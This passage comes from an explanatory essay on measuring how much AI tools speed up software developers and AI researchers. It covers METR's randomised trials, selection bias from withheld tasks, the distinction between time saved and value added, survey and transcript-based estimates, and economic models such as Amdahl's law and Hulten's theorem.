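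The evidence against several simpler explanations is better. When Becker and colleagues used the length of the screen recordings instead of the times developers reported, the slowdown for the same tasks was 25% instead of 24%. Only three of 54 labelled recordings of tasks meant to be done without AI showed anyone using it. Developers who finished all their assigned tasks were slowed by 21%. Developers may have written more code per task with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

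The trial is reasonable evidence that these experts gained little or nothing from the AI tools of early 2025 on short tasks in familiar code. In a note about how it presents its research, METR (2025) worried that readers would take the slowdown to mean that AI tools are not useful in general. The paper does not claim this, and it says later models might speed up the same developers.

### The second trial

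METR began another trial in August 2025, when developers were starting to use more capable coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, including smaller and newer projects than before. Developers again described each task before METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. METR published the results in February 2026 and warned readers not to rely on them (METR, 2026).

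| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Task speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84× (0.72× to 0.98×) |
| Returning developers, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22× (0.92× to 1.61×) |
| New developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04× (0.92× to 1.18×) |

Both new intervals include zero effect. The earlier estimate of 19% more time and the later one of 18% less are not directly comparable, because the first comes from all 16 original developers and the second from only the ten who chose to return.

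METR's main concern was that some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to refuse, but METR thinks the main cause was rising expectations of AI.

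Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned that way. If people abandon the hardest tasks when they cannot use AI, the no-AI tasks they do finish are easier than average, which makes AI look less useful than it is.

Agents made developers' time hard to measure. A developer can give an agent a task and work on something else while it runs. If she reports the whole period, she includes time she spent on other work. If she reports only the minutes she spent typing instructions, she may leave out the time lost switching between tasks. Some developers also said that the quality of the finished work, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed between the two conditions, so the same amount of time could produce better or worse software.

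METR concludes that the true speedup was probably larger than the estimate. The refusals and withheld tasks make this likely, because people who expect AI to help them most are the most reluctant to give it up. But this is an inference about missing data, and it relies partly on developers' beliefs about AI, which the first trial showed to be unreliable.

### How much the missing tasks could hide

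Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI would save 5% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. She submits the six and withholds the four because she doesn't want to risk having to do them without AI. METR will then measure a saving of about 5%, or a speedup of 1.05×, however many tasks like those six it collects.

Without AI, all ten tasks take 600 minutes. With AI, the six submitted tasks take 57 minutes each and the four withheld tasks 24 minutes each, for a total of 342 + 96 = 438 minutes. The true saving is 162 minutes out of 600, or 27%, and the speedup is 1.37×. In general,

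$$\text{true saving} = (1 - w)\,s_{\text{submitted}} + w\,s_{\text{withheld}},$$

where $w$ is the withheld tasks' share of the time all the tasks would take without AI. Randomisation gives a fair estimate of $s_{\text{submitted}}$ but no information about $w$ or $s_{\text{withheld}}$. If AI saved only 20% on the withheld tasks, the true saving would be 11%.

The share of developers who withhold tasks is not the same as $w$. If 40% of developers each withhold 40% of their work, only 16% of all the work is missing. With the same savings as before, the true saving would be about 14%, half the 27% in the first calculation. But withheld tasks may be unusually long. If the developer with ten one-hour tasks submitted all of them and saved 5% on each, but withheld another task that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI, her true saving would be 62%. This assumes she would have spent 20 hours on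 that task without AI, when she might have decided it was not worth doing.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the second trial, estimated an average time saving of 6% across all tasks. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The highest estimate for any one developer was 25%. Developers could therefore predict to some extent where AI would help, as METR's explanation requires, but the observed differences are modest.

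To see how much selection might matter, TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones were near the top of the observed range. This raised the estimated saving to 20%, or a speedup of 1.25×. TFD does not treat this as a best guess. It could be too high, because half is a lot of missing work and TFD tried several cut-offs and deliberately chose one that gave a large difference between tasks. But it could also be too low, because the calculation assumes that withheld tasks resemble submitted ones, while the developer who avoided 20-hour tasks described savings of 90%. The trial cannot narrow the estimate much further.

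### Other ways to measure the effect

METR listed six alternatives, three of which keep a randomised comparison with people who work without AI. One is to run shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay. Developers who refuse to give up AI for months might agree to give it up for a week, though the most enthusiastic users might still refuse. Short experiments would also leave out long projects.

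METR could also randomise people instead of tasks, so that each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing. Participants would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. However, more people might refuse to join, since half of the participants would lose AI completely. The trial would also be less precise, because it would compare a few dozen people, who differ greatly in speed, instead of hundreds of tasks.

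When researchers assign the tasks, participants cannot withhold the ones that AI does best. This design looks like the best of the three for measuring a task speedup, but it loses much of what made the first trial valuable, because few people have five years' experience with a program that researchers chose. The result also depends on which tasks the researchers pick. To learn about AI research, they would need to sample tasks from a laboratory's records and pay people who know its code to do them.

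The other three approaches don't require anyone to give up AI. METR could use records of real work, as He and colleagues did, but the results of such studies vary widely. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's introduction of Claude Code and a similar GitHub tool, cites earlier work that inferred AI use from traces in the code and found anything from no effect to 40% more merged pull requests. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) also mentions automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts. These show in detail what the agent did, but someone still has to estimate how long a person would have needed without it.

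Questionnaires are cheap and can cover people who would never join a trial, but they again rely on people's unreliable beliefs about their own gains. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR's last option is to test what agents can do on their own. This doesn't require anyone to work without AI, but it doesn't measure the time people spend instructing agents and checking their results.

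None of these options deals with differences in quality unless someone inspects the finished work. Lijo proposes a blind check for defects in both conditions, with the results reported alongside the time saved. If AI saves a fraction $\tau$ of an average unaided time $\bar{T}_B$ and raises the share of work with an undetected defect by $\delta$, the saving disappears when each defect costs

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\tau\,\bar{T}_B}{\delta}$$

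minutes to deal with later. In Lijo's example, a tool saves 18 minutes per task but leaves three more defects per hundred tasks, so it is worth using only if a defect costs less than 600 minutes. In the first METR trial, strict reviewers kept most defects out of the finished code, and the measured time included the work of satisfying them. A trial with agents and less human review would need a separate check.

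Researchers could also compare a new model with an older one, so that nobody has to work without AI. That would measure the improvement from one model to the next, but not the total speedup from AI. As of early October 2026, METR does not appear to have published a replacement for the second trial, so its most recent randomised estimates are for the tools of late 2025.

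## Time saved compared with value added

Even if participants withheld no tasks from a trial, it would measure only time saved, whereas a forecaster wants to know how much more the work is worth. The two differ because people change what they do when AI makes some tasks faster. A researcher who would have drawn one chart by hand may ask for ten if AI can make each in two minutes. We could count the time saved as the time she would need to draw ten charts by hand or only one, but neither figure measures what the nine extra charts are worth.

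### Old tasks, new tasks and value

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, consider a worker who divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks. Before AI, task $j$ takes $t_j^0$ hours and she does it $x_j^0$ times. With AI, it takes $t_j^1$ hours and she does it $x_j^1$ times. The function $u$ gives the value of everything she completes, for instance in profit or in papers produced. They define

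$$\text{uplift on old tasks} = \frac{\sum_j t_j^0 x_j^0}{\sum_j t_j^1 x_j^0}, \qquad \text{uplift on new tasks} = \frac{\sum_j t_j^0 x_j^1}{\sum_j t_j^1 x_j^1},$$

$$\text{value uplift} = \frac{u(x^1)}{u(x^0)}.$$

Uplift on old tasks is how many times faster a researcher could get through her pre-AI workload with AI. Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer her present workload would take without AI. The new tasks are everything she does now, including work she does without AI. Value uplift compares what the two workloads are worth.

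METR illustrates this with a software engineer who, before AI, writes four documents and four pull requests a day, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents. She still spends half the day on each kind of task, so she now finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

- Her old workload would take 4 + 2 = 6 hours with AI instead of 8. Her uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or 1.33× (+33%).
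- Her new workload would take 4 + 8 = 12 hours without AI instead of 8. Her uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or 1.5× (+50%).
- If a day's work is worth $\sqrt{\text{documents} \times \text{pull requests}}$, its value rises from 4 to 5.66. Her value uplift is 1.41× (+41%).

The square root is only an assumption for the example. It means extra pull requests add less and less unless she also writes more documents.

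Value uplift lies between the other two. With AI, the engineer could do a third more of both her old tasks in the same eight hours, and that would be worth a third more. If she chooses a different workload, it must be worth at least as much, so her value uplift is at least 1.33×. Before AI, she could have done two-thirds of her new workload in eight hours. She chose four documents and four pull requests instead, so these must have been worth at least two-thirds of the new workload, and her value uplift is at most 1.5×. METR credits the result to Konüs, who proved it in 1924 for the cost of living, using shopping baskets instead of workloads.

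The limits are close together in this example because the speedup is small. In METR's more extreme case, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. Uplift is then 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. If the engineer always spends half her time on pull requests and AI speeds them up by a factor $S$, these uplifts, as multipliers, are $2S/(1+S)$ for old tasks, $\sqrt{S}$ for value and $(1+S)/2$ for new tasks.

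| Speedup on half the work | Uplift on old tasks | Value uplift | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.33× | 1.41× | 1.5× |
| 5× | 1.67× | 2.24× | 3× |
| 8× | 1.78× | 2.83× | 4.5× |
| 20× | 1.90× | 4.47× | 10.5× |

The 8× row fits the researcher who spent half her week coding before AI made her eight times as fast at it, provided that she still spends half her week coding. Her week's research could be worth from 1.78 to 4.5 times as much as before. The 2.83× figure depends on the square root. If every piece of code needed a fixed amount of thinking, the value uplift would be only 1.78×. If code could replace thinking more easily than the square root assumes, she would do best to shift more of her week to coding, and the value uplift would exceed 2.83×.

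The two time measures are easy to confuse. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) considers a 5× speedup on tasks that take up 10% of a person's time. If the tasks took 10% of her time before AI, and she keeps the same mix of tasks, her output rises by 8.7%. If they take 10% of her time now, her present workload would take 40% longer without AI. A survey that asks people how they currently spend their time measures the share with AI, even if the researcher wanted the share before AI.

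### When the ranking fails

The ranking assumes that the worker chooses the most valuable workload she can, knows how much AI speeds up each task, and gains a third more value when she does a third more of everything. METR lists several ways these assumptions can fail and notes that the ranking can reverse.

Workers often have reasons not to choose the most valuable workload. Suppose the engineer's manager rewards pull requests, as the software company with the public target did, and she now writes one document and fourteen pull requests a day. Her uplift on new tasks is 15/8, or 1.88×, but by the square-root formula her day's work is worth 6% less than before she had AI. Such pressure is common. Gupta (2026), in *AI Coding Tools Speed Up Work But Fuel 'Performative Productivity' Crisis*, reports on a survey of more than 1,500 software practitioners by Atlassian, which sells software to such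 teams. In the survey, 41% of developers said they sometimes used AI more than the work required because of perceived expectations. People may also use AI tools that don't yet help them because they expect the practice to be useful later.

A worker may also spend her time in ways that benefit her but not her employer. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in mid-2025. Those who had used generative AI in the previous week reported that it cut their working time by 3.8% on average, but the correlation between the time they saved and the change in their output was 0.008. Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly took the gain as free time at work. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because respondents had to guess both numbers, and random errors in their guesses would also push the correlation towards zero. The distinction still matters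 for forecasts, which need the value to the laboratory rather than to the researcher.

Inaccurate beliefs are a more serious problem, given that developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Suppose the engineer wrongly believes that AI also speeds up writing documents, so she writes six documents and four pull requests. Her uplift on new tasks is 10/8, or 1.25×, which is lower than her uplift on old tasks. Her value uplift is lower still, at 1.22×.

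A worker can also misjudge how often the AI makes mistakes. Lijo models a worker who thinks the AI errs a tenth as often as it does, and so checks its work less. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, she saves about 12 minutes of measured time per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once someone has dealt with the errors she missed. Lijo tested this with an AI model that checked short briefs containing nine figures from company filings. When the prompt understated the error rate tenfold, the model checked seven fewer figures per brief than when it had the true rate, and it missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs rather than none. The experiment did not test people, who might check more or less than the model did.

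Finally, more output may not bring proportionally more value. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding became more productive, but the firms' software output rose less than coding productivity. With agents, reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. A researcher may similarly run out of good uses for more code. If so, even her uplift on old tasks can overstate the gain in value.

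Cunningham and Whitfill offer another definition for such cases: how much more time a person would need without AI to produce work of the same value. The answer can depend on whether "the same value" means the value she produced before AI or the value she produces now. If value rises in proportion to output, both versions equal the ratio of the two values.

Another difficulty is that there is no standard way to divide work into tasks. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) used conversations with Claude to estimate a gain in aggregate productivity of about 17%. They found that people regularly used Claude for tasks making up about 11% of work in the O\*NET database, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time by 80%. METR thinks the estimate is more likely to be too high, even though O\*NET describes work as it was before AI, which on its own might suggest a lower limit. The 80% comes from requests that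 people chose to give Claude, such as translating a particular paragraph, but the calculation applies it to the whole O\*NET entry, which covers all kinds of translation. People probably bring Claude the requests on which it saves the most time.

### Cadillac tasks

Time saved exceeds value added by the most when people take on work only because AI has made it quick. METR calls such work a "Cadillac task". Cunningham compares it to a Cadillac that suddenly costs the same as a Toyota. A buyer who would otherwise have chosen the Toyota gets a better car, but she gains less than the original difference in price, because she would never have paid that much extra for the Cadillac.

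In METR's example, an academic spends four hours of a forty-hour week on a website that would have taken her 30 times as long without AI. Her uplift on new tasks is at least 0.9 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9×. Assuming nothing else she does has become faster, her uplift on old tasks is 1×. If she uses her time well, the website is worth at least four hours of her usual work, but less than 120 hours, since she didn't build it when it would have taken that long. Her value uplift is therefore between 1× and 3.9×, and it is close to 1× if she would have been nearly as happy to spend the four hours on something else.

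If the same website would have taken 300 times as long without AI, her uplift on new tasks becomes 30.9×, although the website is worth no more. Time savings can therefore overstate value without limit, because they rise with the time the task would take by hand, even when nobody would have spent that time on it.

Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them began building apps for personal use when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. He had built almost none before, because even with earlier tools they weren't worth the effort. They argue that the apps' value must therefore have been low relative to the work of building them, so he gained little. But the gain could still be large, because his earlier choice shows only that each app was worth less than the months of work it used to take. Similarly, an AI researcher may have put off an experiment for years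 because it needed three weeks of engineering and might not have worked. If AI cuts the engineering to an afternoon, the experiment may turn out to be the most valuable thing she does that month, though time savings are a bad measure of that gain.

Some evidence suggests that people use AI to do a lot of work they would otherwise have skipped. According to METR, Anthropic's staff said they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without it. One METR employee said the same about roughly half of eight pull requests. That half accounted for about 47% of the time all eight would have taken by hand. Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that Cadillac tasks help explain why workers report feeling 2 to 10 times as productive while economic growth remains modest.

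### What technical workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers about both value and speed. They included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. METR used three questions to measure value. One was how many months respondents would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. This applies Cunningham and Whitfill's definition in terms of time to the value people produce now. The other two were how many copies of the respondent without AI the team would have to hire as a replacement, and what fraction of the value respondents would have produced without AI.

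The median answers to the three value questions ranged from 1.4× to 2×. The median change in speed, which corresponds most closely to uplift on new tasks, was 3×. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, and its size is plausible, since a 3× uplift on new tasks goes with a 2.24× value uplift in METR's example with documents and pull requests. METR had expected a larger gap. Perhaps respondents had few Cadillac tasks, or many of them thought about speed even when asked about value.

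METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median respondent recalled an uplift of 1.3× in March 2025, reported 2× for March 2026 and expected 2.5× in March 2027. The recalled figure is close to the 1.25× that developers in METR's first trial wrongly believed they had gained at about that time. This match shows that technical workers held similar beliefs, but it isn't evidence that those beliefs were right.

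METR gives several reasons to doubt the answers. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, although its own staff and their contacts responded far more often. People with strong views about AI or an unusual amount of experience with it may have been more willing to finish a long survey. The answers to two of the value questions also differed noticeably, although METR intended them to be roughly equivalent.

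To check the highest claims, METR examined the seven people who gave answers of at least 10× on two or more value questions. It found public results of the AI-assisted work for two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others described work that METR doubted current agents could do. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this increased speed or quantity more than value. It had too little information to judge the last two. Seven people are too few to correct the median, and METR still finds it plausible that averages are as high as reported. But the check suggests that a mean would be a poor summary, since a few exaggerated answers could raise it a lot.

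METR recommends that AI companies ask about value in their own surveys and define it carefully. It also suggests asking managers, or staff who study productivity, how much more valuable their colleagues' work has become. These people may judge the value of the work better than the colleagues themselves, though managers who have paid for the tools have an incentive to believe they help.

### Estimates from transcripts and merged code

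Researchers can estimate how long finished work would have taken without AI, rather than asking people to judge their own gains. In a separate study, METR did this using 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. One AI model summarised each session and kept the code changes. Another then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful results without AI. METR instructed it to leave out failed attempts, abandoned work and the time spent setting up agents.

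METR measured the time spent with AI by counting the ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message. It counted each period only once, even if the person was running several sessions. Dividing the estimated time without AI by the time spent with AI gave factors from about 2.1× for one employee to 11.6× for another, or from 1.5× to 13× when statistical uncertainty is included.

These figures measure uplift only on new tasks for which people used Claude Code. Someone who codes for four hours at four times their usual speed and then spends four hours in meetings has an uplift of 2.5× for the day. METR treats its results as a soft upper limit on the gain in productivity, partly because they include Cadillac tasks. The model's time estimates also tended to be too high. When METR compared them with 34 human estimates, they were usually within a factor of two or three but higher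 in most cases. Several staff members estimated their own speedups for a few days' work, and all gave lower figures than the model's central estimates. The count of time spent with AI may also be too low, since it misses any ten-minute period in which someone only read and checked the output.

The employee with the highest speedup factor kept an average of 2.3 main agents working at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. METR notes that its first trial could not measure the benefit of running agents in parallel, because developers did one task at a time. It also warns that the extra work done in parallel may be less valuable. The largest of these speedups, 196×, came from a request to evaluate 23 software tools, which took the employee two messages. Doing the evaluation by hand would have taken 13 hours, which few people would have spent on it.

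Epoch AI adapted the method to study engineers at a frontier laboratory, using 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For each pull request, three AI models estimated how many hours an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. Epoch took the median estimate and added up each contributor's hours for each day they contributed. In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of those days came to at least 24 hours of unassisted work, more than anyone could do in a day. A year earlier the share was 2%, but that figure is based on only 101 days and could plausibly be from 0.7% to 5.8%. The rise from 0.7% in the third quarter of 2025 is firmer evidence of a change.

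Epoch's figures give only the numerator of uplift on new tasks, the hours the work would have taken without AI, because nobody recorded how long the engineers actually worked. An engineer who spent eight hours on code that would have taken 24 hours unassisted would have an uplift of 3×. On three-quarters of the days in the latest quarter, the code was estimated at less than 12 unassisted hours, though the engineers probably had other work too. The estimates are also rough, since the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest for the median pull request. Epoch calls the result an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

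### What a forecast needs and what studies measure

Forecasting research labour requires value uplift, measured for AI researchers with fixed compute. The time-based definition suits this best because it shows how much unassisted research labour would produce the same progress. A forecaster who uses uplift on new tasks instead will count every Cadillac task as if the laboratory would have hired someone to do it, while one who uses uplift on old tasks will leave out whatever researchers gain from work that previously took too long to be worth doing.

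| Study design | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Trial in which researchers set the tasks | Task speedup on those tasks |
| Trial in which participants choose tasks before random assignment | Time saved on a mixture of old and new tasks |
| Field experiment or company records that count finished work | Value uplift, if each extra piece is worth as much as the earlier ones |
| Survey that asks how much longer current work would take without AI | Uplift on new tasks, as people perceive it |
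| Survey that asks how much more valuable people's work is | Value uplift, as people perceive it |
| Estimates from agents' transcripts | Uplift on the new tasks people do with agents |
| Estimates from merged code | Unassisted time for new tasks, without the time actually spent |

Developers in METR's first trial didn't seem to change which tasks they did because of AI, so the time saved was probably close to both uplift on old tasks and value uplift. By the second trial, people who had become used to agents were choosing tasks with agents in mind. Although the trials shared a design, their results would have measured slightly different things even if nobody had withheld any tasks.

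A fixed task removes this problem but also excludes any gain from choosing better tasks. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active time to speed up a program that further trains an existing model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or a newer model, Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8× speedup. Because METR compared the time needed for equally good results, participants couldn't look more productive by doing worse work or adding unnecessary extras. But the pilot covered only one task and, like any comparison between models, didn't measure the gain over working without AI.

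Laboratories can also ask what researchers would give up to keep AI, which measures value more directly than asking about hours saved. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher would trade 40% of the team's headcount to keep coding agents for three months. Taken literally, this means sixty people with agents are worth as much as a hundred without them, a researcher uplift of about 1.67×. But the researchers are guessing about a situation they have not experienced, and they might answer differently if the loss of staff were permanent.

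Cunningham proposes observing people's choices directly. An experimenter could add a small artificial delay to each AI-assisted task and record which tasks people stop doing. Tasks that people drop because of a five-minute delay were worth little more than the time they already took. Tasks they keep doing as the delay grows are worth more. A laboratory could use this pattern to estimate value without asking people how productive they feel.

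## From a speedup to a share of research labour replaced

A forecaster who cannot observe value directly can try to calculate it from a task speedup and a record of how researchers spend their time. The usual argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. AI makes one class of research tasks, such as coding, $g$ times as fast.
2. Before AI, researchers spent a share $\beta$ of their working time on that class.
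3. All other work takes as long as before, and each result still needs the same amount of it.
4. The same research therefore needs only $1 - \beta + \beta/g$ of the labour, and AI has replaced the rest, $\beta(1 - 1/g)$.

The researcher who spent half of her 40-hour week coding and now codes eight times as fast could finish her old week's work in 20 + 2.5 = 22.5 hours. By this argument, AI has replaced 44% of her labour, and her researcher uplift is 40/22.5, or 1.78×. This equals her uplift on old tasks because the argument assumes she keeps the same mix of work.

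This is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not become faster limit the speed of the whole. Anthropic thinks the law applies to organisations too. Even if coding took no time, the researcher's other twenty hours would remain, so her uplift could not exceed 2×. Raising the coding speedup from 8× to 20× would increase the labour replaced only from 44% to about 48%. An error in $\beta$, or in the assumption about her other work, changes the estimate much more.

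### The same calculation in economics

Daron Acemoglu applied this argument to the whole US economy in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He combined an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of work tasks with another that firms could profitably use it for 23% of those within ten years, which gives 4.6% of tasks. From trials of writing and customer support, he took an average saving of 27% in labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of all costs, so the saving in total costs is 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain of 0.66% over ten years in total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined). He put the likely gain lower, at under 0.53%, because the trials covered tasks that AI learns easily.

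Tamkin and McCrory's estimate of about 17% comes from the same kind of multiplication. As METR reconstructs the calculation, they multiplied the 11% of work for which people regularly used Claude by 1.61, the natural logarithm of the 5× speedup.

The logarithm comes from Hulten's theorem, which economists use to work out how an improvement in one activity affects total output. If an activity accounts for 11% of costs and becomes 1% more productive, total output rises by about 0.11%. For such a small change, it hardly matters whether people rearrange their work in response. A 5× speedup is much larger, but one can treat it as about 162 successive improvements of 1%. Adding up their effects gives 0.11 × ln 5, provided the activity stays at 11% of costs throughout.

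Cunningham and Whitfill write the approximation for several tasks as

$$u(x^1) - u(x^0) \approx \sum_j t_j^0 x_j^0 \ln\!\left(\frac{t_j^0}{t_j^1}\right),$$

where the symbols have the same meaning as in their definitions of uplift and value is counted in hours. It assumes that when a task takes 1% less time, people do 1% more of it, so the total time they spend on it never changes. If people instead did everything in fixed proportions, a 5× speedup on 11% of work would save 8.8% of the time and raise output by 9.6%. The assumption about how people respond therefore accounts for nearly half of Tamkin and McCrory's result.

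Tamkin and McCrory's estimate is still more than 25 times Acemoglu's. Differences in the share of tasks explain a factor of 2.4, and differences in the gain per task explain the remaining factor of about 11. Acemoglu used a 27% saving from trials with early chatbots and counted labour as about half of costs, while Tamkin and McCrory used an 80% saving estimated from conversations and took its logarithm. Economists using the same method can therefore reach very different answers, and forecasters who apply it to AI research face the same problem with less data.

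### Easy parts and failed attempts

METR objects that a speedup on chosen requests need not hold for a whole O\*NET task. This objection matters more when people shift towards the easiest work within the task. Suppose a translator spends ten hours a week on a single O\*NET task. She spends one hour on short passages, which AI lets her translate five times as fast, and nine on legal documents, where it doesn't help. Her old workload would take 9.2 hours with AI, a speedup of 1.09×. She then accepts more short passages, until they fill half of the ten hours.

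A researcher with access to her conversations would see that she regularly uses AI for translation, that it makes her requests go five times as fast, and that she still spends ten hours a week translating. Tamkin and McCrory's method would treat all ten hours as five times as productive. METR points out that, with enough shifting of this kind, the speedup on the observed requests can be arbitrarily high while the gain in value is arbitrarily small.

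Similarly, a researcher may give AI the bugs that produce a clear error message and keep those that appear only when a job runs on thousands of chips. Epoch AI tried to limit this problem in its list of research tasks by splitting any task whose parts AI would plausibly automate at very different times.

Speedups estimated from conversations also overstate the gain if they ignore failures. Anthropic (2026) examined conversations from November 2025, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had Claude estimate each task's speedup and judge whether the task had succeeded. Tasks whose prompts needed a college education to understand had a 12× speedup, but Claude completed only 66% of them. Anthropic had estimated from speedups alone that AI could add 1.8 percentage points to annual US labour productivity growth for a decade. Multiplying each time saving by the probability of success lowered the estimate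 to 1.2 points for tasks in Anthropic's chat product and 1.0 for tasks that reached Claude through other companies' software.

Even this correction may be too small, because a failed attempt takes time. If a failure takes as long as a success and the worker then does the task by hand, the share of the original time that she still needs is

$$\frac{1}{g} + (1 - p),$$

where $p$ is the probability of success. With an 8× speedup and a 66% success rate, she needs 0.125 + 0.34 = 0.465 of the original time, so the true speedup is 2.15×. In the researcher's week, AI would then have replaced 27% of the labour instead of 44%. The formula also assumes that she notices every failure.

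Anthropic adds that people bring Claude tasks they expect it to succeed at, so its success rate across all tasks would probably be lower. When Anthropic weighted the tasks in each occupation by Claude's success rate, the effect on software developers was smaller than it had appeared from their use of Claude.

### How researchers divide their time

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of $\beta$ at a frontier laboratory. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports interviews with eight researchers, who described their work but did not record their hours. Two of them expected AI agents to carry out experiments from plain-language descriptions within five years. Those two researchers' descriptions of their time suggested that this could automate half or more of their work.

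Owen also showed the interviewees two test tasks for AI agents. In one, the agent had to replace a component of a language model with a more efficient version, then train and evaluate the result. In the other, it had to fix a timing error in code for graphics chips. Six of the eight thought that AI that could do such tasks would significantly accelerate research, and some of their descriptions again implied that it could automate about half of researchers' hours. A $\beta$ of one half is therefore plausible for research as people did it in 2024, but this is a guess based on a few conversations. One interviewee warned that the effect on research could be much larger or smaller than the share of hours suggests.

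The share also depends on the type of work. Owen's interviewees who ran small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate task, while those involved in large ones described it as a major challenge. One kept a spreadsheet of training jobs by hand. The researchers Forethought interviewed said a small experiment mostly takes coding time, whereas computing power limits large ones. Senior researchers in Owen's sample spent less time on code as they moved into managing others.

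These differences make it risky to average uplifts across people. Suppose half of a laboratory's staff are engineers who used to spend 80% of their time coding, and half are senior researchers who spent 20%. If coding becomes eight times as fast and nothing else changes, the engineers have an uplift of 3.33× and the senior researchers 1.21×, for an average of 2.27×. But suppose every project needs both kinds of work in the old proportions. If engineers can take over some of the senior researchers' work, the laboratory's output rises 1.78×. If they can't, it rises only 1.21×, because projects can't be finished faster than the senior researchers do their part.

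Estimating $\beta$ from today's time records can cause a large error, because $\beta$ is the share from before AI. If the researcher in the running example kept the same mix of work, coding would now take 2.5 of every 22.5 hours, or 11%. Someone who used 11% as $\beta$ would conclude that AI had replaced less than 10% of her labour, when the true figure was 44%. This error becomes more likely as fewer researchers remember how they divided their time before coding agents.

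### When the other work changes too

The assumption that all other work stays the same is probably the weakest premise. The four interviewees who discussed reliability with Owen all said that someone would have to inspect the work of an unreliable AI, and that slow inspection could cancel the gain. Two also said that researchers need to know their code in detail. One of them argued that writing a new experiment by hand, and noticing every decision along the way, is part of how a researcher understands the result. If so, researchers will use some of the time that AI saves on coding to work out what the experiment did.

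Anthropic reports a similar effect on a larger scale. Besides the shortage of code reviewers, it says its staff now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue, so somebody has to choose among them.

On the other hand, AI may help with the rest of the week. In the running example, the researcher's other work took twenty hours.

| Change to the other twenty hours | Time for the old workload | Researcher uplift | Labour replaced |
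|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more, for extra checking | 24.5 hours | 1.63× | 39% |
| None | 22.5 hours | 1.78× | 44% |
| 20% less, because AI helps a little | 18.5 hours | 2.16× | 54% |

Most trials measure coding, where the speedup is already large. At that speed, a 20% saving on the other work would replace more additional labour than making coding instantaneous, since speeding up coding can replace at most 50% of labour in total. A trial of how AI affects experimental design or the interpretation of results would therefore narrow a forecast more than another coding trial, even if it found only a small effect.

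### How far extra code can replace other work

The argument at the start of this section also assumes that each result needs a fixed amount of each kind of work. But a researcher who can easily get code from AI may replace some of her thinking with extra code. For example, she could have AI implement ten designs and test them all at small scale, instead of thinking for a day about which is best.

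The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily she can do this. If it is constant and she divides her time as well as possible, her researcher uplift is

$$U = \left[\beta\, g^{\,\sigma - 1} + (1 - \beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma - 1)},$$

and the labour replaced is $1 - 1/U$. At $\sigma = 0$, the formula reduces to the simple argument, $U = 1/(1 - \beta + \beta/g)$. At $\sigma = 1$ it would require dividing by zero, but as $\sigma$ approaches 1 the uplift approaches $g^\beta$, which is the result of Hulten's theorem with a constant time share. With several classes of task, each with its own time share $\beta_j$ and speedup $g_j$, the expression in brackets becomes $\sum_j \beta_j\, g_j^{\,\sigma-1}$.

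For the running example, with $\beta = 0.5$ and $g = 8$, the simple argument and Hulten's theorem are two of many possible answers.

| Elasticity of substitution | Researcher uplift | Labour replaced | Share of time she now spends coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.78× | 44% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 2.18× | 54% | 26% |
| 1 | 2.83× | 65% | 50% |
| 2 | 4.5× | 78% | 89% |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 8× | 88% | 100% |

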